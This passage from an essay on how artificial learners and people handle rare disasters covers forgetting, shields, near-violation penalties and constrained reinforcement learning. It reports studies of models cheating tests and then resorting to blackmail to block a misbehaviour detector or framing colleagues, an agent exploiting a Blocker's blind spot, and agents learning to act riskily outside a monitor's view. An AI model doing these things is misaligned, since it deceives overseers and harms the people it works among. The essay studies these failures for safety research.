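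People must also be willing to report near misses. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the accusation is true, employees who believe it may not report their next near miss, and the log would then show fewer near misses than occurred.

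Finally, a report would have to name who learned of the event, who decided to carry on, and what reason they gave at the time. Any exception they granted should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to argue for it again instead of pointing to the last safe flight. A single line written on 27 June explaining why the evaluation could continue would have shown whether earlier harmless activity had reassured OpenAI staff or they had some other reason.

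## Experiments with artificial learners

Researchers who study an artificial learner can count every risky action that came before a disaster, repeat the training from the start, and switch off the learning to see what changes. Their experiments show three ways in which a rare disaster can have too little effect on a learner. The disaster may never happen during training. If it does, it makes up a tiny share of the data. And a neural network that has learned from it may later forget it.

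### Disasters that training never produces

Reinforcement learners usually learn from their own actions. In one common method for training language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If each group has 16 answers and one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, 98% of groups contain no disaster, and in those groups a risky answer that went well counts as an ordinary success. If taking the risk tends to raise the score, training will make risky answers more common.

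In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found that a somewhat larger group can worsen the same problem for rare correct answers. Suppose half of all answers are correct and 1 in 100 is correct in an unusual way. In a group of two, both answers often get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The chance that the group changes the model but misses the unusual solution is 49%. This chance rises to 92% in a group of eight, and it takes a group of 300 to reduce it to 5%. Training can miss rare disasters in the same way, because a mix of ordinary good and bad answers is enough to change the model.

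### A tiny share of the data

When a disaster does occur, the learner has to distinguish its effect from a lot of noise. Each trial produces a small proposed change to the policy, and training follows the average of many such changes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if the reward is zero except on an event with probability ε, the size of the average change is at most √ε times the typical size of a single one.

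For an event that happens once in 1,000 trials, this ratio is at most 0.03. Since the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, the learner needs about 1/ε trials, or 1,000, before the signal is as large as the noise. The proof is about rare successes, but it also applies to the penalty for a rare disaster, considered separately from the other rewards. Making the penalty ten times as large doesn't improve the ratio, because the noise also grows tenfold. It only makes the penalty easier to distinguish from the other rewards.

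Designers can also give an agent a separate limit on the average harm it does. *BCPPO* (2026) warns that such a limit can miss rare but very harmful outcomes. For instance, a limit of 1 unit of harm per run allows an agent to do 1 unit of harm every run or 1,000 units once in 1,000 runs. The method in the paper trains several networks to predict harm, each on a different random part of the data, and penalises actions for which their predictions differ. Differing predictions are a useful sign that the data are thin, but if none of the networks was trained on a case where an action went wrong, they may all predict that it is harmless.

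Another approach is to train only on the worst outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained a network to protect someone who has sold an option on a share. The seller loses a lot of money if the share price jumps, which happened rarely in the simulated market. The network traded the share daily for 63 days and was trained to reduce the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. Only about 50 runs out of 50,000 count towards that average.

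One version of the network used those few losses directly, and the other estimated the extreme losses from a curve fitted to a wider set of bad ones. On 100,000 ordinary runs, the two had the same average error, −1.31, where a higher number means a larger loss. On 3,000 runs with the most extreme price rises, the first version lost 17.49 on average and the second 10.03. Such runs are only 1 in 1,000, so this difference changes the overall average by less than 0.01.

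Training on up to 400,000 runs instead of 50,000 didn't consistently improve either version. The curve helps because it uses losses that are milder and more frequent than the disaster, much as a skier can learn from precursors. The curve helps only if the extreme losses follow the same pattern as the milder ones.

### Networks that forget

The simple learner in the theory section stored a separate number for each action. A *deep* reinforcement learner uses a neural network instead, in which a large set of adjustable numbers jointly produces the estimates for every situation. Changing those numbers to improve one estimate also changes others. When an agent learns to avoid a disaster, the disaster disappears from its recent data, and later updates can gradually undo what it learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. (The "catastrophe" in the name is the loss of memory and has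 nothing to do with accidents.)

Avoiding a risky action therefore preserves a simple learner's learned aversion to it, through the hot stove effect, but can erase a network's learned aversion.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016) with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, she moves 0.01 to the left or right, with some random drift, and earns a reward equal to her position. If she goes past either end, she falls off and the game ends. The solution is to move left above a certain point and right below it.

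A standard deep learner, which estimates the value of each action, quickly found a good policy. But as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right, and the player kept falling off the edge. Positions further right give more reward everywhere except at the edge, so an agent that has forgotten the edge moves towards it. In Cart-Pole, a classic test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the same kind of learner also kept failing, and its failures settled at a constant rate.

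Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states into a safe store. The danger store never discards anything, and half of the second network's training examples always come from it, so catastrophes keep the same share of that network's data however rare they become.

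The agent then learns from a modified target:

reward + value of the best next action − λ × F.

F is the estimated chance of catastrophe from the next state, and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty for it. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so even a 10% chance of catastrophe meant a penalty of 4 points, while the most the learner could earn in a single turn was 1.

With this addition, the agents stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, the results depended on how far ahead the fear network looked. When it looked five steps ahead, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the warning came too late to save the pole. Looking 20 steps ahead gave the agents time to recover. The method raised scores in three Atari games, but in one, Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it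 may have learned to trade lives for points.

They also tried a simpler fix, showing the original network its catastrophes more often, and it didn't help. This is a little surprising if the only problem is that disasters are scarce in the data. They conclude that an agent also has to learn about the danger zone around a catastrophe. But they report the comparison in a single sentence, so it is weak evidence against replaying disasters in general.

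The paper also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent with an accurate fear network loses at most λ × ε in average reward. With λ at 40, this bound is useful only if ε is below 2.5%. In Adventure Seeker, the best policy may well spend more time than that in the danger zone, because the most rewarding positions are close to the drop.

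### A human who blocks every catastrophe

An agent with intrinsic fear must still experience some catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried to train an agent without any. For four and a half hours, a human watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game, blocked every catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a second network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the human's decisions and take over for the rest of the training.

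The experiments used catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defences, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When catastrophic actions were blocked, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell by a factor of 50.

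Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that, after the human's shift, received a penalty for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could win in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero.

Two explanations seemed likely. The agent might occasionally pick a bad action by chance, since it chose its actions partly at random, or it might keep forgetting which actions were bad. To find out which, the researchers counted the *attempted* catastrophes of a Pong agent that the Blocker was still protecting, under four conditions.

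| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per game, learning on | Attempts per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action it rated highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Chance does not seem to have been the main cause, because removing the randomness while learning was on made the attempts more frequent. The attempts fell only when the researchers switched off the learning, so the continuing updates must have been causing most of them. After a Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. This pattern fits an agent that repeatedly forgets the danger and learns it again, since an agent that had settled on a safe policy would have kept the probability low.

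The experiment shows that further learning can undo safe behaviour, but it doesn't show exactly what happens inside the network. Switching off learning freezes whatever policy the agent has at that moment. In this case the policy was usually a good one, but an agent with an unsafe policy would stay unsafe.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to obey safety limits while their circumstances changed. One robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. Existing methods generally failed to keep the robots within the limits while also preventing them from forgetting earlier skills. Protecting the parts of the network that had mattered most in earlier tasks helped to some extent. Speeding is much more frequent than disaster, so these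 robots had more chances to relearn their limit than an agent facing a rare disaster would.

The human's job also gets harder as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed for oversight as

seconds per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 decisions. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. As the agent becomes safer, its overseer also gets sparse feedback.

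With an early version of the Blocker for Road Runner, the death rate was very low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect danger. Dying there let the agent replay the first level and collect more points, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

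### Shields that never forget

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) let an agent make each catastrophic mistake once. The program then added the situation and the action to a list and blocked the agent from taking that action in that situation again. This kind of filter on an agent's actions is called a *shield*. Because the list is stored on disk, it doesn't fade the way a network's memory can.

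One experiment used a grid with a goal worth 10 points and occasional lava that subtracted 1,000. About 94% of episodes had no lava. The agent couldn't see the lava, only a signal identifying which arrangement it was facing, so it couldn't apply what it learned about one arrangement to another. Only the method with the shield reliably reached the best policy. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

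Agents trained with the same method but without a shield mostly ended up standing still, as did agents trained with two versions of a risk-averse method. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that the unshielded agents fell into the lava so often that they learned moving was not worthwhile. This resembles the hot stove effect, because an agent that stands still never finds out that most episodes are safe. The two risk-averse agents had even fewer accidents than the shielded one, but only because they hardly moved.

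A shield of this kind needs someone to tell the agent exactly which action was the mistake. That is easy with lava but hard after a car crash, where the fatal decision may have come several seconds earlier. The list also works only if the same situation comes up again in a recognisable form, so the shield couldn't prevent an accident in an arrangement of lava that the agent had never met. The grid had about 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements, and the shield did well because a few were far more common than the rest.

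### How language models choose from experience

Language models can consult a record of earlier outcomes in their context before they choose, which should in principle protect them from forgetting. They usually don't update their weights after each outcome while they work.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the kind of button task that psychologists use with people. One option always paid zero. The other paid 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 10 points otherwise, so it lost a little on average. Over 100 rounds with feedback on both options, people took the gamble 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and on how it received the record of past rounds. In a second task, where the rare outcome was a win of 10 points,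 people and models mostly avoided the gamble, although it was better on average. In the first task, both models underweighted the rare outcome at least as much as people did. In the second, Gemini underweighted it more than people did, and GPT-4o mini underweighted it less.

The models didn't seem to do it for the same reason as people, though. After a large loss, they avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. In the task with the rare loss, between 81% and 98% of their choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. Under the simple learning rule, the models behaved almost as if the learning rate were 1, so that each new outcome erased all the earlier ones. They made little use of earlier outcomes even in some versions of the task where the program gave them the complete record before every choice.

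Newer models may do better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people who saw either written odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through problems step by step, usually chose the option with the better average either way. The leading conversational models, which lack this training, chose it much less often when they saw a list. Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice to the answers and found that most of those conversational models *over*weighted small probabilities in the lists.

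This seems to contradict Horowitz and Plonsky's result, but the tasks were different. The models in the newer study read a finished list and chose once, without feedback on their choice. People who saw the lists also slightly overweighted small probabilities, so reading a list may not have the same effect as experiencing the outcomes. The study's example also used probabilities of 70% and 30%, which are far from those of a rare disaster.

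In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), language models and people played a card game with occasional penalties. The models identified the better decks faster than people did, but the frequency of penalties influenced their choices more than it influenced people's. A learner with this tendency could do well in the game and still be drawn to an option whose only penalty is very rare and enormous.

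Models can also decide too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better at a job. In most runs it settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and stayed with it. If an agent did the same with a risky action that fails once in 500 tries, its first five tries would all be harmless 99% of the time, so it would almost always commit to the risky action.

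### One bad outcome in an agent's notes

Many agents now write notes about their work and read them before the next task. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance outcome can mislead an agent through these notes. The experiment used 11 models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each task offered two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one had worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. A model read about a single earlier run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

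When the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had the lesson from that failure and 0.4% of the time if they had an irrelevant note. They could see the log in both cases. The effect was clear in six of the 11 models and under ten percentage points in the other five.

A lucky success with the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind. Nakayashiki rules out only an effect of ten points or more, but the difference between successes and failures is still large. On this evidence, the notes of current models are more likely to produce a hot stove effect than false confidence. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a similar case in a game where agents combine gems. After one combination failed, the agent soon wrote itself instructions banning two whole classes of combinations it had never tried, and its score stopped improving at 83.

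Neither result rules out that harmless outcomes can mislead an agent. Nakayashiki's models received one lucky success alongside a log of hundreds of runs, whereas a skier has a long series of successes and no such log. An experiment closer to the skier's situation would give an agent several hundred harmless outcomes and notes on each, but no outside record of the risk.

The study offers some evidence that a written description can partly correct a lesson from experience. In half of the tasks, the log also included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The misleading effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 in the other half. Part of that difference may be sensible caution, because without the statement a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken. But even with both the odds and the statement in view, some of the effect remained.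 Ge and colleagues' conversational models also chose better from written odds than from lists of outcomes.

It is still an open question whether feedback makes current models take more risk when the disaster is truly rare. In the Israeli experiment that Erev describes, people knew the odds and still took more risk after five rounds of feedback. A similar test for a model would state a 1 in 1,000 chance of a huge loss, let the model collect hundreds of small gains, and check whether it then took more risk.

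### When breaking a rule pays

Near-violations during training could have a wider effect if they taught a model that rules in general don't matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions contained hints about how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

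The researchers then looked for misconduct in settings unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly higher on a combined measure of misconduct than those that hadn't.

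Some models went through the same training with an extra instruction saying that cheating "is considered aligned behavior in this case". They also learned to cheat, but their misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. So whether the instructions presented cheating as acceptable seems to have affected how far misconduct spread.

This experiment rewarded cheating, which is a stronger influence than failing to punish it, but the two can be hard to separate in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent oversteps a limit in half of its runs and is never penalised for it. If overstepping has no effect on success, it will be equally common in successful and failed runs, and training will not change its frequency on average. But if it raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it will appear in 55% of the successful runs and only 44% of the failed ones. Training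 will then make it more common, even though nobody meant to reward it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how often leading models exploit loopholes to get a high score without doing the intended task. All of them did so at least sometimes in most of the eight settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning made it more frequent. The paper hypothesizes that this behavior may carry over to settings unlike those in training.

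None of these experiments rewarded harmless near-violations of a safety limit and then tested whether the model took larger risks near a real hazard. Cheating on a test is also a different kind of act from driving slightly too fast. Jose and Stastny's results show that rewarded rule-breaking can spread well beyond the original task, but not that every small violation will spread this way.

### Shared experience, simulated disasters and knowledge from text

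Copies of an artificial agent can share their experience directly, which people can't do. In an experiment by Shperberg and colleagues, ten agents that shared one list of mistakes reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists. A large fleet could also collect far more evidence than any person. If a thousand copies each completed 3,000 tasks without harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the risk per task at about one in a million. But the copies also share faults, and if they all work in similar conditions, their three million tasks may amount to far fewer independent trials. A bad update can also make every copy forget the same danger at once.

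An artificial learner can also survive its disasters if they happen in a simulation, and its designers don't have to wait for them to occur by chance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a sampler to find a language model's rare bad outputs, so that the model can learn from many more of them. If such a method raised the share of disasters from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a learner that took the sample at face value would overestimate the danger a hundredfold. Designers can correct for this by counting each disaster at a hundredth of its weight when estimating the real risk. This correction can't account for kinds of disaster that the designers didn't anticipate and the sampler didn't find.

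Language models also start with knowledge from text. A model trained on accident reports may be able to identify a wind-loaded slope as dangerous before it plans its first ski tour, whereas the agents in the Atari games began with no information about what to avoid. Skiers also learn from accident reports, but they read far fewer than a large model is trained on.

Such knowledge may not guide what a model does. In a second part of their experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model gave answers in favor of such cheating, including in debates. The researchers hoped this training would let the model learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. Instead, its misconduct scores after the programming training were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with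 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without being trained on the documents. Barron and Yechiam's students showed a similar gap between what they said about a risk and what they did.

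## What this implies for the design of rewards

Raising the penalty for a disaster has no effect on an artificial learner that never has one. In the earlier example, a risky act earns 1 point but on average loses 1,000 once in 500 tries, and 67% of learners get through 200 tries without a disaster. Those learners value the act at about +1, whether the designers set the penalty at 1,000 points or a million, because they have never received it.

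A larger penalty also has little lasting effect on a learner that receives it but has to keep taking the risky action, because under the simple updating rule its estimate of the action's value soon rises above zero again. Designers therefore need another signal of danger, one that the learner will encounter early and often.

### Penalising near-violations

Suppose that one risky act in ten is also a near-violation that a program can detect, and that the designers subtract c points each time. As long as no disaster happens, the average reward for the risky act is

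1 − c/10,

which is negative once c exceeds 10. A learner has a 90% chance of taking the act 50 times without a disaster, but only about a 0.5% chance of doing so without a near-violation.

If the penalty c is 20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first near-violation lowers even an estimate of +1 to −1. A learner that stops once its estimate falls below zero therefore gives up the risky act after ten tries on average. About 2% of such learners have a disaster by then. Without the penalty, all of them would eventually have one, because nothing else would make them stop.

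The figure of 20 comes from spreading the disaster's penalty of 1,000 over the near-violations. If every disaster begins as a near-violation, one near-violation in 50 ends in disaster, so each carries a penalty of 1,000/50, or 20. The average reward for the risky act is then −1, the same as when the designers penalise only the disaster. But a learner needs only about 140 tries to estimate this average to within one point, compared with roughly 8,000 when they penalise only the disaster.

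The designers still have to know that one near-violation in 50 ends in disaster, and they can't get that figure from the learner's short record. If the true figure is one in 500, the right penalty is 2 points and the risky act is worth +0.8. A penalty of 20 would then teach the learner to give up a good option. Having stopped trying it, the learner would never find out that it was good, which is the hot stove effect.

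A neural network that stops encountering near-violations can forget the penalty for them, as it can with disasters. But when its behavior becomes risky again, it will probably relearn to avoid the danger from a few near-violations instead of another disaster.

### Frequent penalties and severe ones

Most of the direct evidence on frequent and severe penalties comes from people. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, ran four studies in which 816 students and online participants repeatedly had the chance to break a rule for gain. They compared frequent inspections and small fines with rare inspections and large fines, and kept the average cost of a violation equal. (A 1-in-2 chance of losing 2 points, for example, costs as much on average as a 1-in-10 chance of losing 10.)

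People broke the rule less under frequent inspections, even when the researchers announced the large fine in advance to make it more of a deterrent. The advantage was greater for people who had broken the rule more often before enforcement began. It was also greater when inspections were rarer and disappeared when their probability was moderate.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement in Addressing Pandemics* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with a choice much like the one in the running example. The reckless option gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, for an average of −0.22. Participants played 60 rounds in groups of four, knew all the odds, and saw the results of both options after each round. The table shows how often they made the responsible choice under four sets of rules.

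| Rules | Average value of the reckless act | Responsible choices |
|---|---|---|
| One person's recklessness also endangers the others | −0.22 | 9% |
| Responsible players are fully protected and always get 0 | −0.22 | 9% |
| Others in danger, and every reckless act costs a further 1.2 | −1.42 | 85% |
| Others in danger, and a reckless act costs 1.2 more 95% of the time but gains 24 otherwise | −0.16 | 60% |

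Under the first set of rules, it could be sensible to act recklessly when others did, since a responsible player shared the danger without getting the extra point. The second set of rules gave people no such reason, yet in 91% of rounds they chose a gamble with a negative average payoff over a guaranteed 0.

The fourth set is the most informative, because its extra payments made the reckless act slightly better on average, yet people chose it far less often now that it usually turned out worse than the responsible one. So a penalty can change people's behaviour by changing what usually happens, even if it doesn't lower the average reward. But only a one-dollar bonus depended on a player's points, so players had little reason to think hard about losing 60 points.

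A penalty for near-violations that falls on one act in ten may be too infrequent for people. Someone who consults five past outcomes will find no penalty among them 59% of the time. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar limit in simulations of people who rely on small samples. Breaking a rule saved 2 points and led to an average fine of 3. When the simulated enforcers detected 90% of violations, people broke the rule 11% of the time. When enforcers detected only 10% but imposed fines of 30 points, people broke it 54% of the time. The researchers estimated that their policy of gentle enforcement stops working when enforcers detect fewer than about 30% of violations.

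In a laboratory version, 80 students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. One button always gave 1 point. The other, which was forbidden, gave 3 points, or none if the program punished the player. Each group's program could give out up to 200 punishments. In half the groups, it punished one violator per round at random. In the other half, it punished every violation until the 200 ran out. The students pressed the forbidden button 67% of the time when punishment was random and 8% of the time when it was certain. The stricter program also used only 56 punishments on average, because violations never became common.

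When all four students broke the rule under random punishment, each expected 2.25 points, compared with 1 point for obeying, so it made sense to keep breaking it. This result therefore doesn't depend on any quirk in how people treat rare events. The result shows that punishing the first violations can stop a bad habit from spreading through a group. Only the finding about the certainty of punishment applies to a single learner.

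### Do gentle penalties work outside the laboratory?

The same researchers tested the idea on cheating in seven university exams. Each exam took place in two rooms. In one, the proctors drew a seating map straight away, which could later support a formal charge of cheating. In the other, they drew it 50 minutes in, which left them free at the start to glance at, warn or move students who looked at a neighbour's paper. In all seven exams, students in the second room gave lower ratings of how much cheating they thought had gone on, though nobody counted actual cases. If the rooms didn't really differ, the chance of all seven results going in that direction would be 1 in 128.

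*מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית* (Erev, 2018) describes how Erev later applied the method to safety rules in 11 Israeli factories. Each worker received 100 tickets for a lottery with a very small chance of a prize. A worker who broke a safety rule, for instance by working without goggles, lost one ticket if the foreman noticed. The loss was worth almost nothing, but it was likely and immediate. Most workers were happy to take part, and they wore protective equipment more often than before. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the workers had first discussed the dangers and agreed to try the scheme, so the tickets may not be the only cause of the improvement.

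Larger datasets support the same conclusion. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, tracked more than a million cars past speed cameras. After drivers received a ticket, speeding fell by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while higher fines had little additional effect. *Regulation enforcement*, which uses mining data from 2004 to 2009, found that higher penalties alone did not make mines safer, but accidents fell when inspections also increased. Because the extra inspections accompanied higher penalties, the mining data don't show that frequent inspections would have worked with small penalties.

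People often choose severe penalties because they generalise too hastily from experiments in which participants read the odds, according to Erev and Marx (2023) in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*. People who read the odds give a rare, terrible outcome a lot of weight, so a severe penalty looks like a strong deterrent, even though those who live under it rarely experience it.

Frequency matters for many artificial learners for a simpler reason, which is that frequent penalties give a less noisy estimate of the average. Some language models may also have the human problem. The two small models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment mostly picked whichever option had the higher payoff in the previous round. An agent like that would avoid the risky act for one round after each near-violation and then return to it, so only a penalty on nearly every risky act would keep it away.

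### Penalties that move the risk elsewhere

A penalty can push a learner from one danger to a worse one. *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 85 people learned the payoffs of three buttons from experience. The safe button paid 1.35 points on average. The low-risk button paid 2 points but had a 3% chance of losing 20. The high-risk button paid 1.5 and had a 6% chance of losing 20. The researchers then taxed only the low-risk button.

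| | No tax | Tax of 0.4 | Tax of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe button | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Chose the low-risk button | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Chose the high-risk button | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Resulting accident rate | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Under the smaller tax, the low-risk button paid 1.6 in an ordinary round, still more than the high-risk one. The larger tax cut this to 1.2, so the high-risk button usually paid better. In a second experiment, the safe button paid only 0.6. After the first 25 rounds, people pressed the high-risk button 10% of the time under the smaller tax and 49% under the larger one, and the accident rate rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. Yakobi and colleagues had expected the larger tax to reduce accidents if the safe button paid a guaranteed 1.35, but the rate rose in that case too, from 1.9% to 2.3%.

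Yakobi and colleagues attribute this to people's reliance on small samples, whereas *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* (Spektor and Wulff) attributes it to the weight people give to recent outcomes. The second explanation is more worrying for reward design because the simple updating rule also gives recent rewards the most weight. Between accidents, a learner using that rule would come to value the untaxed, more dangerous option at 1.5 and the taxed one at 1.2.

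Designers should penalise the more dangerous option at least as heavily as the milder one, but they can only do this for dangers they have thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way. Its designers can penalise breaking vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage.

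Amodei and colleagues also found problems with more general penalties. If designers penalise any change to the surroundings, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things. Designers can also penalise the robot for getting into positions where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. This is close to penalising a precursor. But a crude penalty on what the robot is able to affect could reward it for destroying the vase, since the robot could no longer break it later.

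A precursor may also be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose only 40% of disasters begin with a detectable near-violation. An agent that learns to avoid every near-violation, and otherwise behaves as before, reduces its risk of disaster per act from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 830. It then records no near-violations, although 60% of the danger remains.

Any penalty on detected violations also rewards the agent for going undetected. Suppose a risky act gains 1 and leads to a near-violation one time in ten, and each detected near-violation carries a penalty of 20. If a monitor catches nine in ten near-violations when the agent works in the open and one in ten when it works out of view, the act is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average in the open and 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 out of view. The agent then learns to take the risk out of view, even if it has no intention to deceive. A monitor's blind spot is a loophole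 like those that leading models exploited in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*.

Designers could offer a smaller penalty to agents that report their own near-violations, much as the aviation regulator is lenient with pilots who do. But an agent out of view expects to lose only 2 points per near-violation, so it will report one only if the penalty for doing so is less than 2. The risky act, however, stays attractive unless the agent expects to lose more than 10 points per near-violation. Designers could satisfy both conditions on average by raising the penalty for hidden near-violations to 200 and setting the penalty for reported ones at 15. But an agent that hid everything would then have a 61% chance of taking the risky act 50 times before its first penalty, so the designers would again be relying on a rare, severe punishment, which they can avoid only with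 better monitoring.

### Caps on harm and objectives that weight the worst outcomes

Instead of choosing the size of a penalty, designers can set a limit on the average harm and let the program find the penalty that enforces it. This is *constrained reinforcement learning*. A common method subtracts λ times the harm from the reward and keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← λ + η × (measured harm − limit),

where η is a small step size and λ never goes below zero. If the agent does too much harm, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the agent stays below the limit, λ falls.

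The method depends on the program being able to measure harm reasonably often. In the running example, the risky act does 2 points of harm on average. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the program measures harm over batches of 200 risky acts. In 67% of batches it measures zero, which is well within the limit, so it lowers λ. In 27% there is exactly one disaster, and it measures 5. It never measures anything close to the true value of 2. If the limit applies to near-violations instead, a batch contains 20 on average and usually between 12 and 28, which is accurate enough for adjusting λ. A cap therefore works best on a frequent event, but like a penalty on near-violations, it then depends on the frequent event tracking the rare one.

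Another option is to change what the agent maximises. *Conditional value at risk* is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's option-hedging network used a version of it with the worst 0.1%. In the running example, disasters make up 0.2% of outcomes, so the worst 1% consists of all the disasters and a few ordinary successes:

(0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 1) / 1 ≈ −199.

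An agent that judges the risky act by this number will avoid it. But the agent needs to have seen some disasters to calculate the number. In a sample of 200 tries, the worst 1% is the two worst tries, and two times in three both of them earned +1. The agent would need about 1,500 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

Once the agent has enough data, this objective can make it too cautious. If disasters happened once in 5,000 tries, the risky act would be worth +0.8 on average, but its worst 1% of outcomes would still average −19. An agent that cared only about the worst cases would never take it. That may be right when the disaster is a death and the gain is a slightly faster delivery, but it's wasteful when the disaster is only an expensive repair. Designers have to decide how much ordinary benefit to give up to avoid the worst outcomes, since this can't be derived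 mathematically.

### Producing the disasters in simulation

A simulator can add disasters to the data, which neither a cap nor a focus on the worst outcomes does. Suppose designers raise the share of disasters in the simulated tries from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5. After they reweight the results to correct for this change, a disaster counts as −10 points and a success as about 1.25. The average is still −1, and about 80 simulated tries now measure it as precisely as 8,000 ordinary ones.

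This takes much less training, and nobody gets hurt. But the weights are calculated from the true rate of 1 in 500, which the designers had to supply. An agent can learn from a simulator what leads to a disaster and how much harm it does, but not how often disasters happen in the real world. If the designers don't know the rate, they can train the agent with several plausible values and see whether its behaviour changes. If it avoids the risky act at all of them, the designers don't need the exact figure.

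### Asking before an unfamiliar action

An agent can also ask someone who already knows the danger. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most algorithms that learn as they go try every kind of behaviour to see what works well, which is a bad plan if one of those behaviours does irreparable harm. The paper argues that AI systems in high-stakes uses should have a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

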